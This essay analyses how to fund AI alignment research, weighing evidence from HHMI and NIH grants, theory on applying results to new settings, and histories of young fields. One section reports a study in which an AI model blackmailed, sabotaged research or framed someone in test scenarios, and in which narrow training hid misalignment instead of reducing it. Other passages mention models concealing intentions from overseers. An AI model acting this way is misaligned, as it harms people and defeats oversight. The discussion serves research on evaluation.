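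One standard deviation of similarity is worth a fourfold increase in expected funding, according to the published estimate. A standard deviation is a modest move. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. Expected funding is the grant's size multiplied by the chance of getting it. Someone with a 10% chance of a $2 million grant expects $200,000, so a fourfold increase could come from a 40% chance of the same grant or from a larger grant.

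A second way to estimate the price of getting scientists to change topic is to compare what calls and open competitions pay. If scientists could change topic for free, they would apply to whichever paid better until the advantage disappeared. If calls keep paying more, the difference should reflect the cost of changing topic. NIH's awards through calls were about 8% larger than open awards in the same area and period, and about 22% larger in the first year when comparing awards to the same person. NIH was therefore paying far less than four times as much, presumably because most applicants had to change topic only slightly. However, scientists may like or dislike calls for other reasons, and this method would count those preferences as part of the cost of changing topic.

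An earlier working paper gives different figures. Its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost of a one-standard-deviation move at an extra $1 million a year and described the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research as "quite similar". According to Dinerstein's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (2019), that version found that many researchers went back to their old topics once the money ended. The published 2020 paper is more reliable, and its findings are more favourable to targeted calls.

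### What the calls produced

Myers also concluded that calls cost more but seem to attract better researchers, and that the gain may outweigh the expense. Supporters of undirected funding seldom mention this. Applicants to the calls had previously written about as many papers as applicants to the open competition (an average of 17.3 against 17.5, counting only papers on which they were first or last author). Afterwards they wrote more, 10.3 against 9.0. These averages include people who didn't win grants, so they describe the applicants and don't measure the effect of a grant.

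Myers isolated the effect of the money by using differences in how far applications fell from the funding line. With the fullest set of controls, winning either kind of grant raised the average standing of the journals a scientist published in by about 7%. Some of his simpler estimates favoured the calls, but the gap disappeared as he controlled for more features of the applicants and projects. He found no sign that the funder's choice of topic lowered the quality of the work.

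This is good evidence that directed funding need not be wasteful, but much weaker evidence that NIH picked better topics than scientists would have. The advantage came from the people who applied, and journal standing doesn't measure whether a gap was worth filling. The advantage also depends on calls being a small part of NIH's funding. If NIH funded everything through calls, it would have to fund the same pool of scientists as before and could no longer count on attracting an unusually productive group.

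That makes the productivity result hard to apply to alignment. NIH scientists who answered a call could have entered a huge open competition instead. Alignment researchers have fewer such options. Most of the other funding sources that Open Philanthropy listed for its applicants were also programmes with a set theme, such as grants for systemic AI safety and a prize competition for safety benchmarks. If calls make up a large part of the available funding, the people who answer them may be no more productive than the rest of the field.

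### Whether alignment researchers are cheaper to redirect

Switching topics could well cost less in alignment than in biomedicine. Myers notes that a single piece of biomedical equipment routinely costs more than $100,000, and a laboratory built around one technique can't easily take up another. Computers used for one kind of alignment experiment can usually run another. Funders can also lend computers, as Schmidt Sciences and the Alignment Project do.

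Many alignment researchers also have less specialized experience to give up when they change topics. Judging by how fast the field has grown, about half of the people working in technical AI safety in 2025 had probably joined since 2022. Someone who has worked on a topic for two years loses less by leaving it than a virologist who has studied one family of viruses for twenty.

But equipment and training aren't the only things that make it hard to change topics. Scientists have preferences about what they study, and in alignment these often come from beliefs about which work will reduce the danger. A researcher who thinks a method will fail on superhuman systems may not want to spend two years on it for any grant a funder would consider. Skills can also be a barrier. A mathematician who studies why neural networks generalise can't quickly start running experiments on AI agents, and the reverse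 move may be harder.

The response to the Alignment Project shows that many people will apply for this kind of money, but it is weaker evidence of how far they moved from their earlier research. Bergemann and Morris are applying methods they already use to a new subject, which takes less effort than learning new ones and may be what the funder wanted. Other applicants may have described their existing work in the language of alignment. A measure based on shared words, like the one Myers used, would count some of that relabelling as a real change of direction, especially in a field whose vocabulary is new.

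Nobody seems to have measured switching costs in alignment, and some of the reasons above suggest they are lower than in biology while others suggest they are higher. They are probably lower for moves between neighbouring experimental topics. There is little reason to expect the same for moves between theory and experiment, or to an approach the researcher doesn't believe in.

### When cheap steering is a good thing

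The easier it is for researchers to switch topics, the more of them a call will move, which helps only if the funder has chosen well. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, and a call moves 10 of them if switching is hard and 40 if it is easy. If each person who moves does work worth 20% more, the field gains 2% in the first case and 8% in the second. If the funder has chosen badly and their work is worth 20% less, the field loses the same amounts. A funder who chooses well 60% of the time would expect to gain 0.4% if switching is hard and 1.6% if it is easy, but each bad choice would do four times as much harm when switching is easy.

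The difficulty of changing topics therefore partly protects biomedicine from its funders' errors, and alignment might have less of that protection. But researchers who can change topics easily can also change back easily, provided someone will fund the work they return to. Myers reports that after the US government restricted funding for research on human embryonic stem cells in 2001, American scientists fell 30–40% behind their foreign counterparts but later recovered, largely by collaborating with people abroad. Alignment researchers could recover in a similar way only if other funders had different priorities.

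How often alignment funders choose the right topics therefore matters more than how cheaply they can move researchers, and the funders are modest about their choices. Open Philanthropy described its list as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and said that it was not meant to identify the objectively most important work. The AI Security Institute similarly warned that the detail it gave on each subject mostly reflected what its team and collaborators had worked on. These admissions are sensible, but they weaken the claim that a funder can see the whole field, because a list based on what the evaluators know may miss the same gaps that they do.

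A call is easier to justify when the funder can identify a specific piece of work that several approaches need and nobody is doing. The call then has to attract only a few people, and the first few people to work on a neglected problem usually each add more than those who join much later. NIH has long used its calls in roughly this way, to supplement an open competition that researchers can still enter if they disagree with its choice of topics.

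## The case that neither result carries over

The arguments for long, flexible grants and for targeted calls both depend on alignment researchers responding much as HHMI and NIH scientists did. A sceptic would reply that both findings come from established fields with secure university careers, experienced reviewers and settled methods, and that nobody knows what the same policies do in fields without them. On this view, a funder should look at how other young fields grew, or study the alignment field directly.

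Nobody seems to have argued this at length in print, but one large alignment funder, Open Philanthropy, has acted partly in line with this view. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser looked for lessons for the funder in the history of bioethics, nanotechnology and other fields. He chose these fields partly because they resembled AI risk research as it was in 2016.

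### What a policy needs in order to work

The sceptical view draws its theory from philosophers who study evidence in social policy. Hardie and Cartwright (2012), in *Evidence alone is not enough*, argue that proving a policy worked in one place is not enough to show it will work in another. Smaller classes raised reading scores in Tennessee. But when California introduced them quickly and on a large scale, it had to hire less experienced teachers and take rooms from other activities, and the policy failed.

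In *Does this policy work here?*, Cartwright, Munro and Kelters (2025) call conditions such as good teachers and spare rooms "support factors", which they equate with moderators. In *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013), Cartwright requires that the policy be able to play the same causal role in both places and that at least some people in the new place have the complete set of support factors.

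The support factors for HHMI probably include a university post to fall back on and colleagues who can recognise a good result. Those for NIH's calls probably include a large pool of trained scientists working on or near almost any topic. Alignment research has less of all of these. Scale could also matter. A philanthropy that gave long appointments to a hundred alignment researchers might run short of qualified reviewers, much as California ran short of experienced teachers.

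Hardie and Cartwright's other main example is more useful for transferring a result. A programme in Tamil Nadu gave mothers food or money and taught them about nutrition, and children ate better. The same programme failed in Bangladesh, where the mother-in-law controls the household's food. It had worked in Tamil Nadu by helping the person who ran the family, so a better version for Bangladesh would have helped the mother-in-law. An alignment funder could make a similar mistake by copying the seven-year length of HHMI's appointments. If those appointments worked because scientists had time to fail once and start again, alignment appointments should last as long as that takes in alignment research.

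### Adjusting a result for a different group

Sometimes arithmetic can correct for a difference between two settings. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine applying the results of a trial in Los Angeles to New York, where people are older on average. Their transport formula is:

P\*(y|do(x)) = Σz P(y|do(x), z) P\*(z)

In this formula, x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is a characteristic that alters the effect, in this case age. P is a probability in Los Angeles and P\* a probability in New York. The vertical bar means "given", and do(x) means someone sets the treatment to x, as an experimenter does, instead of observing who chooses it.

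The left-hand side, P\*(y|do(x)), is the quantity we want to know, the chance of outcome y if New Yorkers received the treatment. On the right, P(y|do(x), z) is the chance of that outcome for people of age z who received it in Los Angeles, P\*(z) is the share of New Yorkers who are that age, and Σz means adding up over all ages. The formula therefore weights the result for each age group in Los Angeles by that group's share of New York's population.

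The same weighting works for average effects. Suppose, as an invented example, that longer grants raise risk-taking by 0.3 standard deviations among researchers with tenure (a permanent academic post) and have no effect on other researchers. In a field where 80% of researchers have tenure, the average effect is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.24 standard deviations. In a field where 10% have it, the average is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.03. A funder in the second field using the first field's average would expect eight times the true effect.

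The formula gives the right answer only if people with the same z respond the same way in both places. Pearl and Bareinboim show how this can fail when z is language skill, which has no effect of its own but is correlated with age. If New Yorkers acquire the skill at a younger age, a New Yorker and an Angeleno with equal skill will tend to differ in age, and so may respond differently.

Tenure could be misleading in the same way. If what matters is confidence about future income, an untenured alignment researcher who could easily get a job at an AI company may feel as secure as a tenured professor. Another who lives from grant to grant may feel less secure than a junior academic.

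### Longer grants and tenure in a real experiment

The invented example exaggerates a real finding. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, surveyed 4,175 professors who did research at about 150 large American universities, in all major fields from engineering to history. 59% had tenure. Each professor imagined receiving a grant of $100,000 to $2 million lasting two to ten years, with the size and length set at random. They then picked, from five options, the two most important changes the grant would let them make in their research. One option was to pursue riskier projects.

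On average, grant length had almost no effect on how many professors chose riskier projects. Longer grants made only the tenured professors more willing to take risks. When a grant became about 2.7 times as long, the change in the share choosing riskier projects was roughly 10 percentage points higher among tenured professors than among the others. For an increase from five years to seven, as at HHMI, the difference would be about three points.

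Myers and Tham suggest that a longer grant encourages only people who already have the job security, reputation or resources to take risks. Untenured professors may face a performance review so soon that extra years of funding make no difference to them. This fits the HHMI result, because the scientists in that study were elite researchers who probably had tenure or were clearly on track for it.

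Probably few alignment researchers have tenure, since many work for companies and non-profits. If Myers and Tham are right about the reason, longer grants might achieve little for these researchers. A funder might then do better to offer job security directly, for instance through a salaried post that outlasts any one project, though Myers and Tham's experiment did not test this.

Their other results are also discouraging for anyone who hopes to change research through grant terms. Larger grants made professors more likely to expand existing projects and less likely to try new directions. The average professor would give up only about $50,000 of a grant to make it a year longer. Myers and Tham conclude that grant design affects who applies more than how the winners behave.

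But these professors were predicting their own behaviour, with no real money at stake. Only about 3% of the people Myers and Tham emailed completed the survey, although respondents had similar grants and publications to the rest. Because everyone had to pick two options, the answers show their priorities but not the total amount of risk they would take. Tenure wasn't randomly assigned, so the experiment can't separate the effect of job security from that of the other things that come with tenure. The experiment is good evidence that the effect of longer grants varies between people, but weaker evidence about why.

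### People the studies left out

Reweighting also requires the original study to include some people of every kind found in the new setting. *Overlap violations in external validity* (2024) defines a study's "transportable population" as everyone to whom its results could feasibly apply. If the target group includes people outside that population, the study provides no P(y|do(x), z) for them to put in the formula, even if we know exactly how many of them there are.

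To extend the invented example, suppose that 10% of an alignment funder's applicants have tenure, 50% are untenured academics, and 40% are independent researchers, a group the study didn't cover. The average effect is then 0.03 + 0.4e, where e is the unknown effect on independent researchers. If e could be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.3, the average could be anywhere from −0.09 to 0.15, so the funder can't tell whether longer grants would increase risk-taking.

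Myers and Tham surveyed only professors, and the HHMI study compared scientists who already ran laboratories. Neither provides much evidence about a recent graduate doing alignment research on a one-year grant.

Similarly, if being young changes how a whole field responds to long grants, data from mature fields can't show by how much. Economists could in principle compare biomedical specialties that were once new with older ones, but a sample of 73 HHMI investigators is too small to divide that way.

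### The extrapolator's circle

Even if the data include every kind of person, reweighting corrects only for how common each kind is. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, points out that the same factor can have different effects in different places. Extra tutoring may make schooling more effective where pupils use it to review their lessons, and less effective where classmates look down on anyone who needs it. Adjusting for the amount of tutoring would then push the prediction in the wrong direction.

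Checking for such differences leads to a problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To know that two settings are alike enough, we may have to learn so much about the new one that we no longer need the old study. For example, a funder that already knew how alignment researchers respond to long grants would not need the HHMI result.

Steel's solution is to compare only a late stage of the process, one that any effect must pass through. His example is aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes cancer in animals. To find out whether it also causes cancer in people, scientists could compare a late step in how animals and humans process it, without tracing all the earlier ones. For long grants, the late step might be researchers starting projects they would otherwise have avoided.

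Khosrowi objects that this rarely works for new policies. Where nobody has handed out mosquito nets, we can't observe whether people will sleep under them or use them for fishing. He suggests asking people, but warns that they may misjudge what they would do or have reasons to mislead.

Myers and Tham did something close to this with professors, and a funder could cheaply ask alignment researchers the same questions. The answers wouldn't show whether long grants lead to better research, but they would provide evidence on the step the sceptic doubts most. A trial within alignment would test that step more directly.

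### What other young fields can teach

Muehlhauser's main conclusion is that most of the obvious ways to build up a young field have been tried and often work. For academic research, these include fellowships, conferences, professorships, research centres and requests for proposals.

Muehlhauser studied bioethics most closely. In the 1960s, heart transplants and research scandals raised ethical questions that American doctors mostly didn't want to spend time on. Philosophers and theologians took them up, with money from philanthropies and a government fund for the humanities. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which opened in 1971, had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of medical schools required a course in medical ethics or bioethics. He estimates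 that philanthropies and other early funders achieved much of this with $10 million to $20 million.

That looks encouraging for alignment funders, who have similar sums to spend. But Muehlhauser couldn't establish whether bioethics funders had steered the work or left it to the scholars, which is what someone choosing between open grants and targeted calls most needs to know. He also thinks the funders "got lucky". Bioethics succeeded by gaining influence over hospitals, courts and teaching, but alignment researchers could gain influence just as quickly without finding a way to make AI safe.

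The campaign to build a conservative legal movement in the United States is more relevant to how funders should behave. Its donors at first paid for regional law firms that depended on local businesses, which often dropped their principles when profits were at stake. After a critical report in 1980, many donors moved their money to organisations with a longer-term intellectual programme, which did much better. The case is evidence that funders should be willing to change their minds, whoever picks the topics.

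Muehlhauser also looked at two fields that grew slowly, cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology (which aims to build objects atom by atom). Advocates of both sought publicity before they had done much technical work, and they disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields, who then shut them out. He is unsure how much this mattered, since both fields may have stalled simply because their central claims were implausible.

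### Did the Rockefeller Foundation create molecular biology?

Molecular biology is the biggest example of a science that a funder supposedly built. In the 1920s, the Rockefeller philanthropies mostly paid for university buildings and endowments, partly to avoid seeming to dictate research. This changed when Warren Weaver, a mathematical physicist, took over the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division in 1932.

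Kohler (1976), in *The Management of Science*, describes Weaver as a "manager of science" who chose projects to fit an elaborate plan. The plan was to bring the methods of physics and chemistry into biology, and Weaver paid for work with new tools such as ultracentrifuges and X-ray crystallography. The programme ran from 1933 to 1951, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. Weaver is usually credited with coining the name "molecular biology" in 1938.

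Some admirers make much stronger claims. *A report on scientific branch creation*, a post on a forum about progress, credits Weaver with having "basically created the field". Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation establishes molecular biology* describes the foundation as "almost singlehandedly" establishing it. If that were right, it would be a striking success for a funder that chose the subject.

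Historians disagree about how much credit the foundation deserves. *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* notes that many regard its early support as vital. But Kohler found nothing new in Weaver's idea, since reformers in several branches of biology were already promoting it. In 1982 the historian Pnina Abir-Am argued that the foundation had sped up the spread of physical techniques, but that its contribution to the discipline that emerged in the 1960s was smaller than it seemed. Four historians published replies to her argument.

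They were arguing partly about when the field began. Weaver wrote in a letter that it began in the mid-1930s and grew rapidly from the late 1940s. If it began in the 1960s instead, the foundation's share of the credit is harder to establish, because governments had by then overtaken private foundations as funders of science.

Perhaps nobody could have named the right problems in advance, either. García Deister (2011), in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología*, examines how François Jacob and Jacques Monod discovered how bacteria switch genes on and off, for which they shared a Nobel Prize. In 1950s Paris, Jacob was studying viruses that lie dormant in bacteria and Monod was studying how bacteria make enzymes. Gene regulation became a definite problem to solve only after they came to see their results as signs of the same phenomenon. The chemist Linus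 Pauling had not included it among the great problems of biology he set out for the foundation in 1945. The foundation's money was still useful, because it helped to equip Monod's department, but no call for proposals could have specified the discovery.

Weaver's methods don't clearly match either side's position in the dispute over alignment funding. He chose a broad area, as supporters of targeted calls recommend. But García Deister quotes a later book in which Kohler argues that Weaver cared less about solving particular problems than about helping individuals who worked across disciplines. Even if molecular biology were entirely due to Weaver, we couldn't tell whether his choice of area or his choice of people was responsible.

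### Whether history is a better guide

The historical cases are closer to alignment in age than NIH-funded biology is, but they are much weaker evidence of cause and effect. There are only a few, each with one outcome and dozens of possible causes. Muehlhauser also picked cases that had good sources, and probably few historians have written about fields that died early. If nine in ten successful fields held workshops, a funder can learn little from that unless failed fields held fewer. The HHMI study, for all its faults, had hundreds of comparison scientists and a record of what everyone had produced beforehand.

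A sceptic who says that the HHMI result depends on support factors that alignment lacks has to ask the same about the results from bioethics and molecular biology. Youth is only one point of resemblance between those fields and alignment. Bioethicists benefited from doctors' neglect of medical ethics, and then from courts and government commissions that wanted expert advice. Alignment researchers may get similar demand from governments, but AI companies haven't left the subject to outsiders.

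A funder that rejects all outside evidence still has to make assumptions. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers like to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because listing what might go wrong looks prudent while stating an assumption invites criticism. An alignment funder must still decide how long its grants will last, and if it ignores both the economists and the historians, it will rely on its own hunches.

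The sceptic is right that nobody should expect HHMI's 97% increase in top papers, or the fourfold price of changing topic at NIH, to reappear in alignment. But that doesn't make a few histories of young fields a better guide to the terms of a grant. Those histories are more useful on other matters, such as how to attract scholars to a new subject without antagonising neighbouring fields. On the length of grants, Myers and Tham's survey is more useful than HHMI's average or Weaver's career, because it points to a factor funders can check, namely whether the people they support have a secure job to return to if a risky project fails.

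## Research without agreed problems or measures of success

Job security protects researchers whose projects fail, but it helps less in a field where researchers can't agree on whether a project failed. HHMI could ask eminent biologists to judge an investigator's results, and economists studying HHMI could use citations as a rough measure of what other biologists thought of the work. Many alignment researchers doubt that their field has comparable standards yet, and often call it preparadigmatic.

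### What Kuhn meant

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn described how a field becomes a mature science. At first, rival schools hold different assumptions and concentrate on the phenomena their own theories explain best. One of his examples is early eighteenth-century research on electricity. Some researchers treated attraction as fundamental, others gave repulsion equal weight, and others thought of electricity as a fluid that ran through conductors. Benjamin Franklin's theory won most of them over, largely because it explained the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge. Researchers could then stop arguing about foundations and work on the detailed problems the theory raised. Kuhn called this kind of work normal science.

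A paradigm in this sense is above all a successful solution that shows people how to solve other problems. It gains acceptance by dealing with a few problems that researchers have "come to recognize as acute". So researchers in a preparadigmatic field may agree on some of their problems but lack a solution good enough to win over people who started from different assumptions.

Kuhn added in a 1969 postscript that the early schools have paradigms too, and that the kind of paradigm changes as a field matures. Members of an early school can recognise good work by their own standards, but people in other schools may not accept their judgement.

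### Whether alignment research fits

People who call alignment preparadigmatic mainly cite disagreement about what counts as progress. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes rules for the field, such as announcing a study's design in advance and keeping claims in proportion to the evidence. It builds on essays in which Nora Ammann of PIBBSS asked what counts as evidence in alignment and how to measure progress. Biomedical researchers also argue about announcing designs in advance, but they seldom have to ask what progress against a disease would look like.

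The disagreement extends to the field's goals. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three things that researchers mean by an aligned system:

- It does the tasks that its developers or users want done.
- It doesn't create or worsen harmful trends in society.
- It doesn't pursue undesirable aims of its own, which in the worst case could lead it to take control from people.

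They argue that the same piece of work can help with one of these and make another worse. For example, reducing a model's tendency to invent facts limits the spread of misinformation, but someone worried about a takeover may object that it also makes the model more competent, and perhaps better at deceiving its overseers. Similarly, developers can train a model never to write down reasoning that looks objectionable. Users may be happier, but the model learns to hide its intentions.

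Others think parts of the field already have a paradigm, and interpretability is the usual example. Its researchers share many methods and can check whether an account of a model's inner workings predicts what the model does. The field has also had a common list of problems for a decade. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) recounts that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* defined a technical agenda around five problems, including how to supervise AI on tasks that people find hard to judge and how to stop it from gaming its reward.

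*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) is more optimistic about measurement. Its author thinks that models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. One measure is how well models follow their developers' written specifications. But the graphs illustrate the author's intuitions, and many people who worry about an AI takeover would want evidence of something other than obedience to a specification.

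A third group thinks Kuhn's scheme gets too much attention. Kuhn supported it with case studies, and critics object that nobody has tested it systematically. They also say he was writing mostly about sciences like physics, where researchers want to understand the world, whereas alignment researchers want to build a working system that is good for people. On this view, alignment researchers broadly agree on their goal but are confused about how to achieve it. And if theories of AI turn out to be as messy as biology, most of the useful work may come after researchers understand the broad outline, without a single breakthrough like Franklin's.

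The critics are probably right that the label explains little by itself, but Jha and colleagues give good reason to doubt that everyone agrees on the goals. A funder can instead ask reviewers from different schools whether they would accept a particular result as progress. They may well agree about a tool that detects when a model is lying about a known fact, and disagree about a theorem on idealised agents. The biomedical findings should apply better to work where reviewers agree on what counts as progress.

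### What citations would measure

Azoulay and colleagues' main result is that HHMI investigators published more papers among the 1% most cited. What such a result would mean in alignment depends on which alignment papers people cite most. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) picks four canonical papers, based on expert judgement and on citation counts above 1,000 each. All four are about training models with human feedback or building helpful assistants. One introduced InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions and a forerunner of ChatGPT.

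Alignment researchers disagree about whether this was progress. *What just happened?*, a critical history by someone who joined OpenAI in 2021, says the work on human feedback differed little from what someone who only wanted more powerful AI would have done. People preferred a small InstructGPT model's answers to those of a version of GPT-3 with more than 100 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The author thinks the technique helped make ChatGPT appealing, and that ChatGPT's launch drew billions of dollars into AI development. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique, has defended the work and doubts that it made much difference to ChatGPT.

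Citations can't settle this dispute, because people who build commercial chatbots have as much reason to cite these papers as people who worry about losing control of AI. Biologists have similar disputes, for instance over experiments that make viruses more dangerous, but few think their field's most cited work made the diseases they study worse.

Citations also depend on the size of the audience. Jha and colleagues report that papers on AI safety and papers on AI ethics mostly cite work from their own field. If smaller schools of thought behave the same way, a theoretical result that only fifty people can follow will have far fewer citations than a training technique that thousands of engineers use, even if it impresses all fifty. An alignment funder who repeated the HHMI study and counted top-cited papers might conclude that long grants worked best for people whose research was commercially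 useful.

The second part of Manso's approach, rewarding later success, is hard to apply to alignment research. A funder who uses the wrong measure of success will reward the wrong people, and researchers who expect this will change their work to suit the measure. This problem doesn't make the HHMI result less credible in biology, or show that alignment researchers would waste long grants.

### What test scores would measure

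Tests of AI models can mislead, although they seem a better measure because they examine the models' behaviour directly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows how. It used three fictional scenarios in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. On average, the model did so 22% of the time.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, but this reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning well about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples cut it to about 1%. Judged by this test alone, the problem was almost solved, but training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. The researchers warn that this kind of training makes misalignment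 harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

They then tried training the model to give good advice to users who faced ethical dilemmas of their own. The model did as well on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much training text, and it did better on a broader assessment. Two projects could therefore report the same score to a funder even though only one had found a method that works outside the test.

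The experiment is also evidence that alignment researchers can sometimes tell good work from bad. Kutasov and colleagues kept some measures out of the training, and these showed which method was weaker. A funder could ask grantees to do the same, and could have someone else run the final tests.

Held-out tests have limits too. Petri, for example, uses one AI model to probe another for bad behaviour, and Anthropic describes evaluations like it as "only proxies for real-world misalignment". Medical researchers also rely on proxies, such as a drug's effect on cholesterol, but they can eventually count how many patients had heart attacks. Alignment researchers who are mainly concerned with systems far more capable than today's can't make a similar check until those systems exist, and by then a bad result might be a catastrophe.

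Experts may not know how much their methods would miss, even for present systems. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, assessed Anthropic's view that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because alignment training had made them safe. But they weren't confident that their methods would detect a higher risk.

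The review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal report, so people with more access might do better. But a philanthropy trying to find out whether five years of grants had made AI safer would usually have less access than these reviewers had.

### Exploring without knowing what worked

Poor measures of success affect researchers as well as funders. HHMI investigators get regular criticism from leading scientists, and in Manso's model exploration is worthwhile only because people learn from their first attempt. In the earlier two-period example, the known method worked half the time. The new one had a 40% chance of working at first, which rose to 80% after a success and fell to about 13% after a failure. Trying the new method first gave 1.02 expected successes, only slightly more than the 1.00 from using the known method twice.

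Now suppose the researcher can't tell whether the first attempt worked. The estimate for the new method stays at 40%, so the best choice for the second period is the known method, and the expected total is 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.90. The researcher is still free to switch methods, but would do better on average by using the known method in both periods.

Feedback in practice is usually somewhere between perfect and useless. Let *a* be the probability that the researcher judges the first attempt correctly, whether it succeeded or failed. Someone who acts on that judgement can expect

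0.40 + 0.32*a* + 0.08(1 − *a*) + 0.50(0.4 + 0.2*a*) = 0.68 + 0.34*a*

The first term covers the first period. The next two cover the cases in which the researcher keeps the new method, either correctly after a success or mistakenly after a failure. The last covers the case in which the researcher returns to the known method.

| What the researcher learns from the first attempt | Expected successes, new method first | Known method throughout |
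|---|---|---|
| Whether it worked, with certainty | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Whether it worked, with an 80% chance of being right | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Nothing | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| That it worked, whether or not it did | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Exploring beats the known method only if the feedback is right more than 94% of the time. The last row is like a test that a model passes because its developers trained it on similar cases. A researcher who trusts such a test does worse than one with no test, because the false success leads them to keep using a method they should have dropped.

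Longer grants partly make up for mediocre feedback, but they can't replace feedback altogether. Over five periods, a researcher who judges the new method once, after the first attempt, needs to be right only about 72% of the time. But if the feedback is worthless, the explorer ends up 0.1 successes behind however long the grant lasts.

A supporter of transfer could reply that alignment has no method that works half the time. If the known method succeeds only 30% of the time, a researcher should try the new one, which has a 40% chance of success, even without feedback. But without feedback, the researcher never has a reason to stop using the new method, and expects 0.80 successes instead of the 0.90 that reliable feedback would allow. Ammann's experience with theoretical projects that failed for lack of experiments to guide them may illustrate this problem.

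These numbers are all invented, and nobody has measured how often alignment researchers judge their own results correctly. The rate surely varies within the field. A researcher who builds a test for cheating can run it on a dozen models and soon find out whether it catches the ones that cheat. Someone who works out how to align a system much smarter than any person may have only the opinions of colleagues to judge the result by, and those colleagues may belong to another school of thought. HHMI's combination of freedom and patience suits the first researcher better, although people usually recommend it for the second.

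### How NIH panels treated risk

No biomedical study has compared long grants in fields with and without agreed standards. The closest is *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025), which examines whether NIH treats risky work differently when reviewers have less information to judge it by. The study covers 103,164 cycles of R01 and equivalent grants from 1980 to 2015. A cycle runs from one competitive review to the next, and about 45% of them ended in renewal.

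They judged how risky each grant was from the papers it produced, using four measures. Two compare pairs of the standard keywords that professional indexers assign to biomedical papers. For each measure, the table shows how much less often NIH renewed the riskiest tenth of grants than the safest tenth, after adjusting for differences in scientists, institutions and grant types.

| Measure of risk | A grant scores high if | Fall in renewal rate |
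|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | its papers include both highly cited and barely cited ones | 9.5 points (about 21%) |
| Disruption | later papers cite its work but ignore the earlier work it drew on | 11.1 points (24%) |
| Pivoting | its papers combine keywords that the scientist had not combined in the previous five years | 6.9 points (15%) |
| Standing out | its papers combine keywords that no one else funded through the same institute and panel was using | 4.0 points (about 10%) |

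The penalty for pivoting applied even when reviewers had approved the change of subject in advance. If a scientist described the change in the original proposal and then made it, NIH was still less likely to renew the grant.

On most measures, the penalty was larger for scientists on their first R01 and for those within ten years of finishing their training. Members of the National Academy of Sciences, whose abilities reviewers already knew, seemed to suffer less, although there were too few of them for a precise estimate. The penalty also grew with the novelty of the research for pivoting and standing out, but for the other two measures the economists could not distinguish the penalties for more and less novel work.

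Azoulay and Greenblatt think a funder should do the reverse and tolerate more risk when nobody knows much about a subject or a scientist, because a risky project then has more chance of turning up something surprisingly valuable. Among the grants that NIH did renew, they found that the riskier ones led to papers that patents cited more often, though for extreme outcomes this depended on which other factors they took into account. If the risky grants that were renewed did better than the safe ones, NIH was probably holding risky grants to too high a standard.

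These are associations, and NIH may have turned down some risky grants for good reasons that the data don't capture. The economists think the true penalty may be larger, because the measures rely on published papers and so miss projects that failed completely, and because NIH had already rejected many risky proposals before the first cycle.

Novelty by itself was associated with more frequent renewal of NIH grants. Azoulay and Greenblatt counted a grant as novel if its papers combined keywords that no paper had combined until about three years earlier. Their result seems to contradict *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016), which reports the experiment that Veugelers and colleagues cite. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, producing 2,130 pairings, and found that reviewers gave lower scores to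 highly novel proposals. The results may differ because those reviewers were judging plans, whereas an NIH panel considering a renewal can see what the new idea has already produced.

Boudreau and colleagues also found that reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own expertise, although people often worry that members of a school of thought will favour their own kind of work. In this experiment, specialists seem to have been quicker to see the faults in proposals they understood well.

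### A new topic in a field with old standards

These studies strengthen the case that the worry about panels also applies to alignment. Biomedical reviewers mostly agree on what makes a good experiment, yet they still favoured safe work and were hardest on the scientists they knew least about. Many alignment researchers are new to the field, so a panel will often be judging people with short records. Its members also agree less about methods, which makes it harder to judge a project on its merits.

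But the size of the penalty can't be applied to alignment research, because even the most novel NIH grant belongs to a field with shared standards. Azoulay and Greenblatt's example is Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's discovery that a bacterium causes stomach inflammation and ulcers. Most doctors blamed stress and acid and didn't believe them, but everyone could agree on what would count as evidence. Marshall and Warren found the bacterium in patients, and Marshall swallowed some and developed gastritis. An alignment researcher who thinks that a training method will fail on superhuman systems can't offer sceptics a demonstration like that.

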